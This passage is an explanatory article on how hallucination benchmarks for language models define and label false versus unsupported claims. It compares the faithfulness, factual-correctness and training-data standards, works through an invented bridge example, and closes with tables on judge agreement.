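# Defining hallucination in factuality benchmarks: false claims, unsupported claims and yes-or-no labels

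## What a hallucination benchmark does

Researchers say a language model hallucinates when it generates text that is false or that is not supported by the document it is supposed to be based on. A factuality benchmark measures how often this happens. It gives models a fixed set of prompts, marks their answers by a set procedure, and produces a number for each model. For example, the software company Vectara keeps a leaderboard for models that summarise a supplied document. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, rates on that leaderboard on 22 October 2026 ranged from 6.5 percent to 19.2 percent for the latest models of four companies: Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

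To interpret those percentages, readers need to know which statements Vectara counted as hallucinations. A different definition could have produced different percentages from the same summaries.

### From prompt to score

Hallucination benchmarks differ in their details, but they all give a model a prompt and mark the answer it returns. The prompt can be, for example, a question, or an instruction together with a document. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put 300 questions from three public question sets to each of three small models, and so had 900 question-answer pairs to mark. *HalluHard* (2026) instead uses conversations in which a second model plays the user and writes follow-up questions after the opening one.

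An answer usually contains several claims, which a person or program has to find. A claim is a statement that something is the case, and an atomic claim states a single fact. "Marie Curie came from Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic claims, and a model could get one right and the other wrong. In *HalluHard*, software extracts the claims and checks them one at a time. Other benchmarks don't write the claims down, and the labeller reads the whole answer and splits it into claims mentally, if at all.

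A benchmark checks claims against a reference, which may be a short gold answer (the answer that a question set's makers recorded as correct), a supplied document, an encyclopedia, web pages or an expert. The *HalluHard* pipeline searches the web for each claim, fetching five candidate sources at a time for at most five rounds, and stops early if a planning model judges the evidence sufficient. The reference supports a claim if it gives sufficient evidence that the claim is true, and contradicts it if it gives sufficient evidence that the claim is false. Often it does neither, and the claim is then merely unsupported, meaning that it may be true or false.

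The labeller makes the comparison. Valjakka and colleagues used a human annotator, who looked first at the gold answer and could consult outside sources when it did not settle a specific claim. Many benchmarks instead use a judge, a language model that assigns the labels, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Several of the studies that Valjakka and colleagues review used a cruder method, ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share. They accepted an answer as correct if its overlap with the gold answer passed a threshold. One study set the threshold at 0.3 and another at 0.5, so an answer with an overlap of 0.4 would count as correct in the first study and as a hallucination in the second.

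A label is the labeller's verdict on a claim, a stretch of text or a whole answer. A single yes-or-no verdict on whether a whole answer contains a hallucination is a violation label. The score summarises the labels as a number, often a hallucination rate, which is the share of items that the labeller marked as hallucinated. The items are claims in *HalluHard*, whereas Valjakka and colleagues counted answers. Their main annotator found hallucinations in 38.0 percent of answers from Gemma-2-9B, 44.7 percent from Llama-3-8B and 51.0 percent from Mistral-7B. The rate varied much more between question sets than between models. Across all three models, it was 72.3 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 30.3 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

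Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, formally describe a benchmark by these ingredients: its examples, whether a model produced the outputs in ordinary use or somebody constructed them, the unit that receives a label, the available labels, the rule for assigning them and the metric. They study detectors, programs that flag hallucinations, and treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. Two scores are directly comparable only when the ingredients are similar enough. The same is true of scores for models. If one model hallucinates 15 percent of the time on one benchmark and another model 10 percent of the time on a different one, the second model may be better, or its benchmark may have had easier questions or a more lenient labeling rule.

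### Checking the labeller

A label is not much use if a second labeller would have assigned a different one. The obvious check is to have two labellers mark the same answers independently and see how often they agree, but the raw figure overstates how well they are doing. Suppose that two people each mark 20 answers in 100 as hallucinated, entirely at random. They will still agree on about 68 of the 100, mostly because both say no to the same answers. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

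κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. κ is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the labellers reached. It is 1 when they agree on every item, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. If the two people in the example agreed on 84 answers out of 100, κ would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

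If one of the two labellers is a judge, κ measures how closely the judge's labels match a person's. But κ measures only consistency. Valjakka and colleagues warn that raters can agree with one another while all applying a different rule from the one the benchmark's makers intended.

### Where the word came from

Early uses of "hallucination" in artificial intelligence were positive. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) traces one to computer vision in 2000, where the word was associated with useful techniques such as sharpening a low-resolution image or filling in a missing part. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) dates the term's use for generated text to a 2017 paper on turning structured data into prose. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018)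 then applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material".

The idea of hallucination was fairly easy to apply in translation, because the source sentence fixes what the output should say and the failures were obvious. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes translations unrelated in meaning to the source, and others that repeat the same phrase. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that hallucinations are substantially rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering, and hard to observe in clean data. Some researchers induced them by adding misspellings or wrong capital letters to the input.

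Summarisation was harder, because a good summary rewords and condenses, and a writer who knows the subject tends to add things. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinating if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document count as supported. Three trained annotators marked five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from automatic systems and one by the journalist. Depending on the system, 73.1 to 79.3 percent of the automatic summaries contained hallucinations, as did 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries.

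The journalists were presumably not making things up. Their sentences introduced the articles and often included true details that the rest of the text did not repeat. One gave the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, which counts as a hallucination under the definition because the article never mentions it. Most of the automatic systems' hallucinations under the same definition were real errors. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the document, while intrinsic ones distort what is in it. Annotators who consulted sources such as Wikipedia and Google found that over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues reported that researchers had reached no consensus on whether to tolerate true additions. They favoured accepting them where they improved the summary.

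Then chatbots became common, and people asked them questions without attaching a document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) accounts for this by giving "hallucination" two meanings in a footnote. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model told to use only a given text makes up information that isn't in it. An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model "confidently provides false information about the world" without reference to a particular text. OpenAI measured the two separately, and GPT-4 improved on the latest GPT-3.5 by 29 percentage points at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and by 19 points at avoiding open-domain ones.

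Others kept one definition but broadened it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, recount how the 2022 survey defined hallucination as content "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and how the survey and many later papers then widened "source" to include knowledge bases or general knowledge of the world. This changed what it means for a claim to be missing from the source. A summary is meant to restate a document, so any claim that isn't in the document is arguably a fault. An answer to an open question has no document to restate. If the gold answer is three words long, nearly everything else the model writes will be missing from it, though much of that may be true. Some researchers kept using "hallucination" for claims the source doesn't support, while others began using it for false claims.

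Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, reviewed 103 publications and found no agreed use of the term. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked at text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also asked 24 first authors whether hallucination should be distinguished from an admission of uncertainty, such as "I don't know". Twenty-three said yes, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the confusion comes from researchers not applying a distinction they accept. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), comparing results across benchmarks "partly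 compares definitions rather than methods".

Liu and colleagues give a simple example. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open questions might not, because the reply is true.

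### Six claims about a bridge

A slightly longer example, entirely invented, shows more of the difficulty. A user asks a model about the Harrow Street Bridge, and the reference is one sentence: "The Harrow Street Bridge is a steel arch bridge, opened in 1931 and designed by Ada Quill." The model's answer makes six claims. The brackets give what a diligent checker would find outside the reference and are not part of the answer.

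1. The bridge is a steel arch bridge.
2. It opened in 1934.
3. Quill designed it.
4. Workers repainted it in 1988. (Council records confirm this.)
5. 5,000 people attended the opening. (A newspaper archive shows this to be false.)
6. Quill first sketched it on a train. (No record exists on the point.)

Claims 1 and 3 are not hallucinations, because the reference supports them. Claim 2 contradicts the reference, and almost everyone would label it a hallucination. Claim 5 is also false, but a labeller has to check the newspaper archive to find that out. A labeller who has only the reference sentence can't tell which of claims 4, 5 and 6 are false, because the sentence doesn't mention paint, crowds or trains.

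People who have seen all the evidence disagree about whether claim 4 is a hallucination. A reader who expects the answer to stay within the reference will count it as one, because the model added something the reference does not contain. That rule is sensible if the user asked only for a summary of that sentence. A reader who wants to know whether the answer misleads anybody will not count it, because the bridge was repainted in 1988 and the user is better informed for knowing it.

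Claim 6 is awkward for a different reason. No record of the sketch exists, so the model had nothing to draw on and very likely produced the detail because it sounded right. A user who repeated the story would be passing on something nobody has reason to believe. Norman and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, because their definition covers statements that a human expert judges "unverified", provided that the model offers them without qualifying language. But nobody can show that Quill did not sketch the bridge on a train, so a labeller who marks the claim as an error asserts more than the evidence supports. For Liu and colleagues, an answer counts as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, and a claim that nobody can evaluate should be labelled unknown. The answer contains two, three or four hallucinations, depending on how a reader treats claims 4 and 6.

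## Three standards an answer can be held to

Benchmark makers have used three standards to decide what counts as a hallucination. A true but unsupported claim, such as the one about the repainting of the Harrow Street Bridge, counts under some of these standards but not others.

Faithfulness requires the reference to support everything in the answer, so the claim about the repainting fails. Factual correctness requires only that nothing in the answer be false, so the claim passes, because council records confirm it. Consistency with training data requires the answer to agree with the text the model was trained on. The verdict then depends on whether that text included the council records or anything based on them, which a labeller usually cannot find out.

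A false claim can also meet one standard and fail the others. Suppose that the training data included a local history website that wrongly put the crowd at the bridge's opening at 5,000. An answer that repeats the figure is consistent with the training data, but it is not factually correct, and it is not faithful because the figure isn't in the reference.

Researchers have used the common term "extrinsic hallucination" for all three standards, so it can be hard to tell which one a given researcher means.

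### What "extrinsic" has meant

Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic by where their material comes from, not by whether they are true. One system, summarising an article about the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had held it. Another system gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is extrinsic because the name isn't in the article. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" in a journalist's summary as an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct.

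The 2022 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* kept the two terms but redefined them. Output is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, so "extrinsic" there means roughly what "merely unsupported" means here. In the survey's example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. "President Obama" would change from intrinsic to extrinsic under these definitions, because the article does not contradict it.

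The survey also classifies a real person's email address as a hallucination if the model memorised it during training and recites it, because the address does not appear in the input.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefined both terms again in *HalluLens*, although three of them had also worked on the survey. They define an intrinsic hallucination as anything inconsistent with the input, including a claim that the input merely fails to support, and an extrinsic hallucination as anything inconsistent with the training data. The claim about Chinese vaccine trials therefore becomes intrinsic, and the memorised email address can no longer be extrinsic, because it came from the training data. But the new definition of "extrinsic" keeps the survey's condition that the input neither supports nor refutes the content, so a claim missing from a supplied document could fall under either heading.

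Some later researchers have adopted the newer sense. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses three HalluLens tasks to test for extrinsic hallucination and a set of answers written from retrieved documents to test for intrinsic hallucination. Others mix the senses. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes extrinsic hallucinations as "inconsistent with training data or reality". Training data contain many falsehoods and omit many truths, so a claim can easily meet one of these standards and fail the other. Readers who see an extrinsic hallucination rate therefore have to check whether it measures claims that are missing from a document, inconsistent with the training data or untrue.

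### Training data as the standard

Bang and colleagues left truth out of the definition because judging truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may dispute which authority to use. At least in principle, there is no such dispute about what the model had access to.

Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Olympics. In one example, a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Games took place, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The correct answer is Paris, but they do not count Tokyo as a hallucination, because it was correct according to the training data. An answer of Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, would be a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers Paris has hallucinated,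 even though the Games were in Paris.

The distinction helps in deciding how to fix a model. The Tokyo answer can be fixed with newer information, for instance from a search engine. To avoid errors like the Cape Town answer, the model should decline when it does not know, which makes hallucinations rarer without adding any knowledge.

This standard is harder to accept as a general definition, because text collected from the web contains support for nearly everything. Bang and colleagues do not count content as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. They therefore reclassify TruthfulQA, a popular test on which models often repeat misconceptions learned from people, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. By the same standard, a model that told a user the moon landings were staged would not be hallucinating if it based the claim on a few forum posts in its training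 data.

To apply the definition, Bang and colleagues needed to know what was in the training data of thirteen models. They assumed that it included Wikipedia, which they used as a stand-in for the rest. Their PreciseWikiQA task draws on 5,000 well-written Wikipedia pages, 500 from each of ten levels of prominence. A language model takes a section of each page and writes a question that the section answers in a few words. The model under test answers from memory, and a judge marks the answer as correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Bang and colleagues count both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations, reasoning that the question has an answer and the model should have known it.

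In the LongWiki task, the models write at least a paragraph, and a pipeline of language models extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues left out web search because current web pages would show whether a claim is true today, not whether it agrees with the training data. The NonExistentRefusal prompts are about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a model has hallucinated if it describes them as real.

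OpenAI's GPT-4o answered nearly all the PreciseWikiQA questions and hallucinated in 45 percent of its answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 57 percent of the questions and hallucinated in 27 percent of the answers it did give. GPT-4o also treated invented things as real 42 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the Llama model.

The weak point is the use of Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards agency, gives this as one reason why the risks of generative AI are hard to estimate. The data also contain far more than Wikipedia. If a model learned a true detail about a cyclone from a newspaper archive and the LongWiki pipeline finds no support for it on Wikipedia, the model's score falls even though the claim agrees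 with the training data. A model also loses marks if it follows the archive where the archive and Wikipedia disagree, although under Bang and colleagues' rule support anywhere in the training data is enough. In practice, LongWiki measures agreement with Wikipedia, which is much closer to ordinary fact-checking than the definition suggests.

The assumption is less of a problem for the other two tasks. A prominent Wikipedia page is almost certainly in a large model's training data, so a wrong answer about it shows that the model failed to retain or recall material it was trained on. The task with invented names hardly depends on the assumption, because there is nothing true to learn about a bookstore that does not exist.

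*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses training data differently, to catch answers that are right by luck. It defines a "procedural hallucination" as a response in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports any of them. A model that had never seen the council records and guessed 1988 for the repainting would be an example. The concern is reasonable, since a model that guesses correctly once may be wrong the next time. But a labeller who sees only the answer can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. The formula is also too broad as written, because it counts a statement as supported only if a single item in the training data supports it. A model that took Quill's year of birth from one document and age at death from another, and correctly worked out the year of death, would have hallucinated.

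Some writers would rather replace the word "hallucination", and the replacements imply standards of their own. NIST prefers "confabulation", and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Its main definition is false content that a system presents confidently, which combines a test of factual correctness with a condition about tone. But it also includes output that departs from the input or contradicts the system's earlier statements, so "confabulation" covers nearly as many standards as "hallucination". In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt held that "bullshit need not be false". Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's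 to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it says true things. They may be right about how the model produces text, but their definition sets no standard for the text itself, so a benchmark built on it would give every answer the same label.

### The reference world

Liu and colleagues, who published their definition in December 2025 and revised it in 2026, don't choose between the standards. They leave the choice as a set of blanks, which the makers of each benchmark have to fill in for an input x:

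- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules about which combinations of the two are allowed.
- The view function, V, picks out the part of that world that bears on the input. In their examples this is the part the model can see, such as a supplied article.
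- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, T, takes an atomic claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given the reference world and the policy.

If C(y) is the set of atomic claims in an answer y, the definition is:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

One of their examples is a summary of an earnings report. In the article, a company's revenue is $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but according to the summary, the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. Under the policy, the article is the only source of truth. The claim about expectations is false, and one false claim is enough for the summary to count as hallucinated, even though the revenue figure is true.

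The condition does not include the view function, so an answer can count as a hallucination even if the model had no access to the reference world. For example, a model with no documents to consult is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami. Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the winner was Jon Fosse. By the same reasoning, the Tokyo answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the world of late 2024. Bang and colleagues could keep their own verdict only by making the training data the reference world.

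In the Sherlock Holmes case, the verdict depends on the conflict policy. The model's reply, that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, contains two claims. If the policy is to trust the passage over everything else, the claim that Holmes has no real address is false, because the passage gives an address for him. The claim that he is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't cover it. The one false claim makes the reply a hallucination. If the policy is that facts about the real world override the passage, both claims are true and the reply is fine.

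The policy also determines whether the answer most users would have wanted is labelled true. "221B Baker Street" is true if the passage has priority. If the real world has priority and the labeller takes the claim literally, it is false and counts as a hallucination, even though the model read the passage correctly. The definition favours neither policy, and Liu and colleagues ask only that a benchmark's makers state which one they used.

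### Why "unknown" does not count

Liu and colleagues treat a hallucination as a visible sign that the model represents the world incorrectly. A claim whose truth value is unknown doesn't conflict with the reference world, so it can't be such a sign. Their example is a question about the capital of Freedonia, a made-up country in a Marx Brothers film. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The claims about Freedstadt are false, while the truth value of the population claim is unknown because the document gives no figure.

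This answer still counts as a hallucination because it names Freedstadt as the capital. But an answer that gave only the population would have passed, even though the model made up that figure just as surely as it made up the capital. Many people would call making up a figure this way the purest kind of hallucination.

Liu and colleagues would classify some of these cases differently. They separate wrong beliefs about the world from errors of incentive, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. They also discuss a rival view, that overconfidence is the main problem and admitting uncertainty would fix it. They reply that a web-browsing agent that fails to detect a "Submit" button can avoid hallucinating by saying it is unsure how to proceed, but it will still fail to submit the form. This is a good reason to care about more than confidence,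 but it does not show that a confident invention should pass when nobody can refute it. In their limitations section, Liu and colleagues allow that unknown claims may need their own rules.

### Whether it covers the older definitions

Liu and colleagues say that their definition subsumes the earlier ones. It easily covers factual correctness when the reference world is the real world. Faithfulness is harder to cover, because an extrinsic hallucination in the survey's sense is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source is the whole reference world, the truth function returns unknown for that claim, so the definition doesn't count it as a hallucination.

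This would remove most of what Maynez and colleagues counted as hallucinations. Of the summaries from the best of their four systems, 73.1 percent contained a hallucination, but only 16.9 percent contained an intrinsic one, and 56.2 percent contained only extrinsic ones. If the truth function returned unknown for all of those, the system's hallucination rate would fall from 73 percent to 17 percent, even though its summaries would be the same.

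The earnings example contains a solution, though Liu and colleagues do not develop it. One rule of its reference world makes the article "a complete and authoritative description of the events", so anything the article omits did not happen in that world. A claim that would otherwise be merely unsupported is therefore false, and extrinsic hallucination counts as hallucination again.

The rule has odd effects, however. If the world consists only of the one-sentence description of the Harrow Street Bridge, the claim that workers repainted the bridge in 1988 is false, and the claim that nobody has ever painted it is true. A model could add "the bridge has never been repainted" to its summary and receive credit for a true claim, although the description contains nothing about paint. Under faithfulness as Maynez and colleagues understood it, saying that the bridge was repainted and saying that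 it never was would both be hallucinations.

A neater fix is to read every sentence of a summary as a claim about the document. "Workers repainted it in 1988" then means that, according to the document, workers repainted it in 1988. This is false, and so is the claim that, according to the document, nobody ever repainted it. Liu and colleagues let each benchmark's makers decide how to extract claims, so their framework permits this reading. But then extrinsic hallucinations count as hallucinations again only because of how the claims are worded, and two benchmarks with the same reference world and the same policy could still label the same summary differently.

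So the definition unifies the older ones in that each can, with some care, be written in its notation, but they still disagree. It is mainly useful as a checklist, and Liu and colleagues recommend it partly for that purpose. If Bang and colleagues had had to write down their reference world, for example, they would have had to choose between "the training data" and "Wikipedia", and the difference between the two would have been obvious.

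### Worlds built to order

The blanks are easiest to fill in for a world that somebody has built. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of built world. In the gridworlds, a character moves through rooms that contain objects, doors, fires and floods, and the model reads a text version of what the character observes. In the chess worlds, the model sees either a position or a list of moves from which it must work out the position. The terminal worlds are recordings of a software agent working on a Linux computer. The model then answers fixed-form questions about whether an object is present, how many there are, or what will happen after a given move. The benchmark has 839 questions about the gridworlds, 350 about chess and 529 about the terminal recordings.

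No human labels the answers. A program computes the right answer from the state of the gridworld, and a chess engine computes it from the board. But GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions, using records of how the files had changed, and rated whether each could be answered unambiguously, so those labels depend partly on a language model's accuracy.

Some of the worlds contain sources that disagree. A signpost in a gridworld may contradict what the character has seen, and the policy is to trust the character's own observations. Models still often went with the signpost. In chess, Liu and colleagues sometimes added a one-line text record of the position with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 0.3 percent of questions without the record and 4.0 percent with the corrupted one. Because the board stayed visible, the increase can reasonably be attributed to the conflicting source. Such an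 effect would be very hard to isolate with ordinary questions.

The overall rates, in percent, varied considerably between worlds. All the models below except GPT-4o used extended reasoning. The chess figures are for positions without the text record.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |
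| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 62.9 | 38.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower hallucination rate than o3 in the gridworlds, but its rate at chess was about twelve times higher. It may just be weaker at chess, so it is unclear what these rates measure. In their paper on the definition of hallucination, Liu and colleagues insist that not every wrong answer is a hallucination, but HalluWorld counts every wrong answer to a question as one, including a miscalculation of which floor tiles will be under water several steps later.

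The scoring also departs from the definition on questions whose right answer is "cannot determine", where any definite answer counts as a hallucination. Suppose such a question concerns a room the character has never entered. The simulator contains a fact about that room, so a guess may be true, and under the definition a true claim is never a hallucination. HalluWorld penalises the guess anyway because the model had no evidence for it. This penalty is sensible, but it applies the standard that Liu and colleagues set aside when they decided that only false claims count, unless a definite answer also implicitly claims that the evidence was sufficient.

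GPT-5.5 got 0.1 percent of these questions wrong in the gridworlds, where they were among the easiest, and 23.1 percent wrong in the terminal recordings, where they were the hardest. If the order of difficulty can reverse between two artificial worlds, a rate from either is a poor guide to how often a model will hallucinate about medicine or local history. The experiments with conflicting sources should carry over better because they show that a model may rely on a written notice over what it has observed, a weakness that designers can look for elsewhere.

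The automatic labels do not carry over to ordinary questions, which have no simulator behind them and are answered in free text, so somebody has to extract the claims. Liu and colleagues accept that open questions have no single complete reference world, and suggest using a limited, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. That makes the labels reproducible but leaves many more claims unknown. Unless Wikipedia covered the bridge in detail, a snapshot would leave the claims about the repainting, the crowd of 5,000 and the sketch on the train unknown, even though the crowd figure is false.

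## False claims and merely unsupported claims

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. In the notation that Valjakka and colleagues borrow from logic, R ⊨ c means that the reference R supports the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. R ⊭ c means only that R does not support c, which is a weaker statement than R ⊨ ¬c. If a consistent reference contradicts a claim, it also fails to support that claim, but there are many other claims it fails to support because it never mentions their subject.

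In the invented answer about the Harrow Street Bridge, the one-sentence description contradicts only the claim that the bridge opened in 1934. It neither supports nor contradicts three other claims, about the repainting, the crowd and the sketch on the train. A benchmark that counts only contradicted claims therefore finds one hallucination in the answer, while one that counts all unsupported claims finds four.

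### From three labels to two

Fact-checking researchers used separate labels for false and unsupported claims before chatbots became common. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for instance by negating them or replacing one person with another. In a separate stage, annotators used the introductions of Wikipedia pages to label each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They judged whether the sentences they had selected, taken alone, gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. "Not enough info" was meant for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle. But annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, so the label presumably also covers some claims that a longer search would have settled.

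It was not always obvious whether evidence refuted a claim. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. To label it refuted, annotators needed more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. But Thorne and colleagues also write that the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" can refute the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island. The verdicts differ because an island can't be in both Hawaii and Fiji. Annotators have to know this already, although the guidelines required them to set aside their knowledge of the world. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that allows more than two labellers.

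*HoVer* (2020), a dataset of claims that require several facts to check, combines "refuted" and "not enough info" into a single label, "not supported", because the distinction was too subjective. One of its examples is "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". According to the evidence, the English director Christopher Nolan directed that year's *The Dark Knight*. An annotator might well choose "refuted" because Nolan is English, but Bale could have made another film in 2010 with an American director.

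Many later benchmarks also use two labels. *TRUE* (2022), which puts several datasets into a common format for testing automatic checkers, treats FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a model to check long answers with web searches and label each claim as either supported or unsupported. They pay particular attention to its false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. This rate makes no distinction between claims that the evidence shows to be false and claims on which there is no evidence.

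Other papers label false claims and unsupported claims separately. *AVeriTeC* (2023), which takes its claims from fact-checking websites, notes that many fact-checkers mark a claim as refuted merely because they found no evidence for it. Its annotators had to relabel such claims as "not enough evidence". *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, uses three labels, but the third covers both unsupported claims and claims that some search results support and others contradict.

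Counting unsupported claims as hallucinations can change a result noticeably even when most claims have support. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable because there was too little outside evidence. The hallucination rate is therefore 6.5 percent, but it would be 9.1 percent under a yes-or-no label that counted the unverifiable claims as hallucinated.

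### Two rules for one label

Valjakka and colleagues study violation labels, written as 1 for a hallucination and 0 for none, and state the two competing rules as formulas. For an answer a and a reference R:

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if and only if R ⊭ c for at least one claim c in a

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if and only if, for at least one claim c in a, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and not true

The faithfulness rule gives a label of 1 for even one unsupported claim. The factual correctness rule gives a label of 1 only for a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific claim that is untrue. A specific claim gives a date, name, number, place or other identifiable detail.

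Suppose a user asks when the Harrow Street Bridge opened, and the gold answer is "1931". The two rules give the same label to three of these four answers.

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 0 | 0 |
| "1934" | 1 | 1 |
| "1931, in front of 5,000 people" | 1 | 1 |
| "1931, and workers repainted it in 1988" | 1 | 0 |

The faithfulness and factual correctness rules differ only on the last answer, which is correct and adds a true claim (claim 4 from the original example). Both rules count the claim about the crowd as a hallucination, but for different reasons. It fails the faithfulness rule because the gold answer does not mention a crowd, and the factual correctness rule because a newspaper archive shows the figure to be false.

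A fifth answer shows a gap in the factual correctness rule: "1931, and the designer first sketched it on a train." In the formula, "true" means that the annotator judged the claim to be correct. No record of the sketch exists, so nobody could judge this claim correct, and the label should be 1. But under the written instructions, annotators look for a claim that is "factually false" after outside checking. Nobody can show that this claim is false either, so the label should be 0. The formula allows only two outcomes, but evidence may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving unknown claims a separate truth value.

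### The rules applied to 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues suspected that many benchmarks are meant to measure factual correctness but actually measure something closer to faithfulness, because they label answers by comparing them with a short gold answer. To test this, they labelled their 900 answers by hand under the factual correctness rule and compared the results with those of automatic labellers. They took about 100 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (κ = 0.81).

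Seven judges then labelled all 900 answers under three prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the gold answer contradicts or does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. The factual correctness prompt states that the gold answer does not contradict a claim merely by omitting it, and has the judge work through a series of questions. The third prompt adds rules for awkward cases, such as a gold answer of "unknown", but brought no consistent improvement.

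This table gives κ between each judge and the main human annotator, first with the faithfulness prompt and then with the factual correctness prompt. The columns show which model wrote the answers.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
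| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
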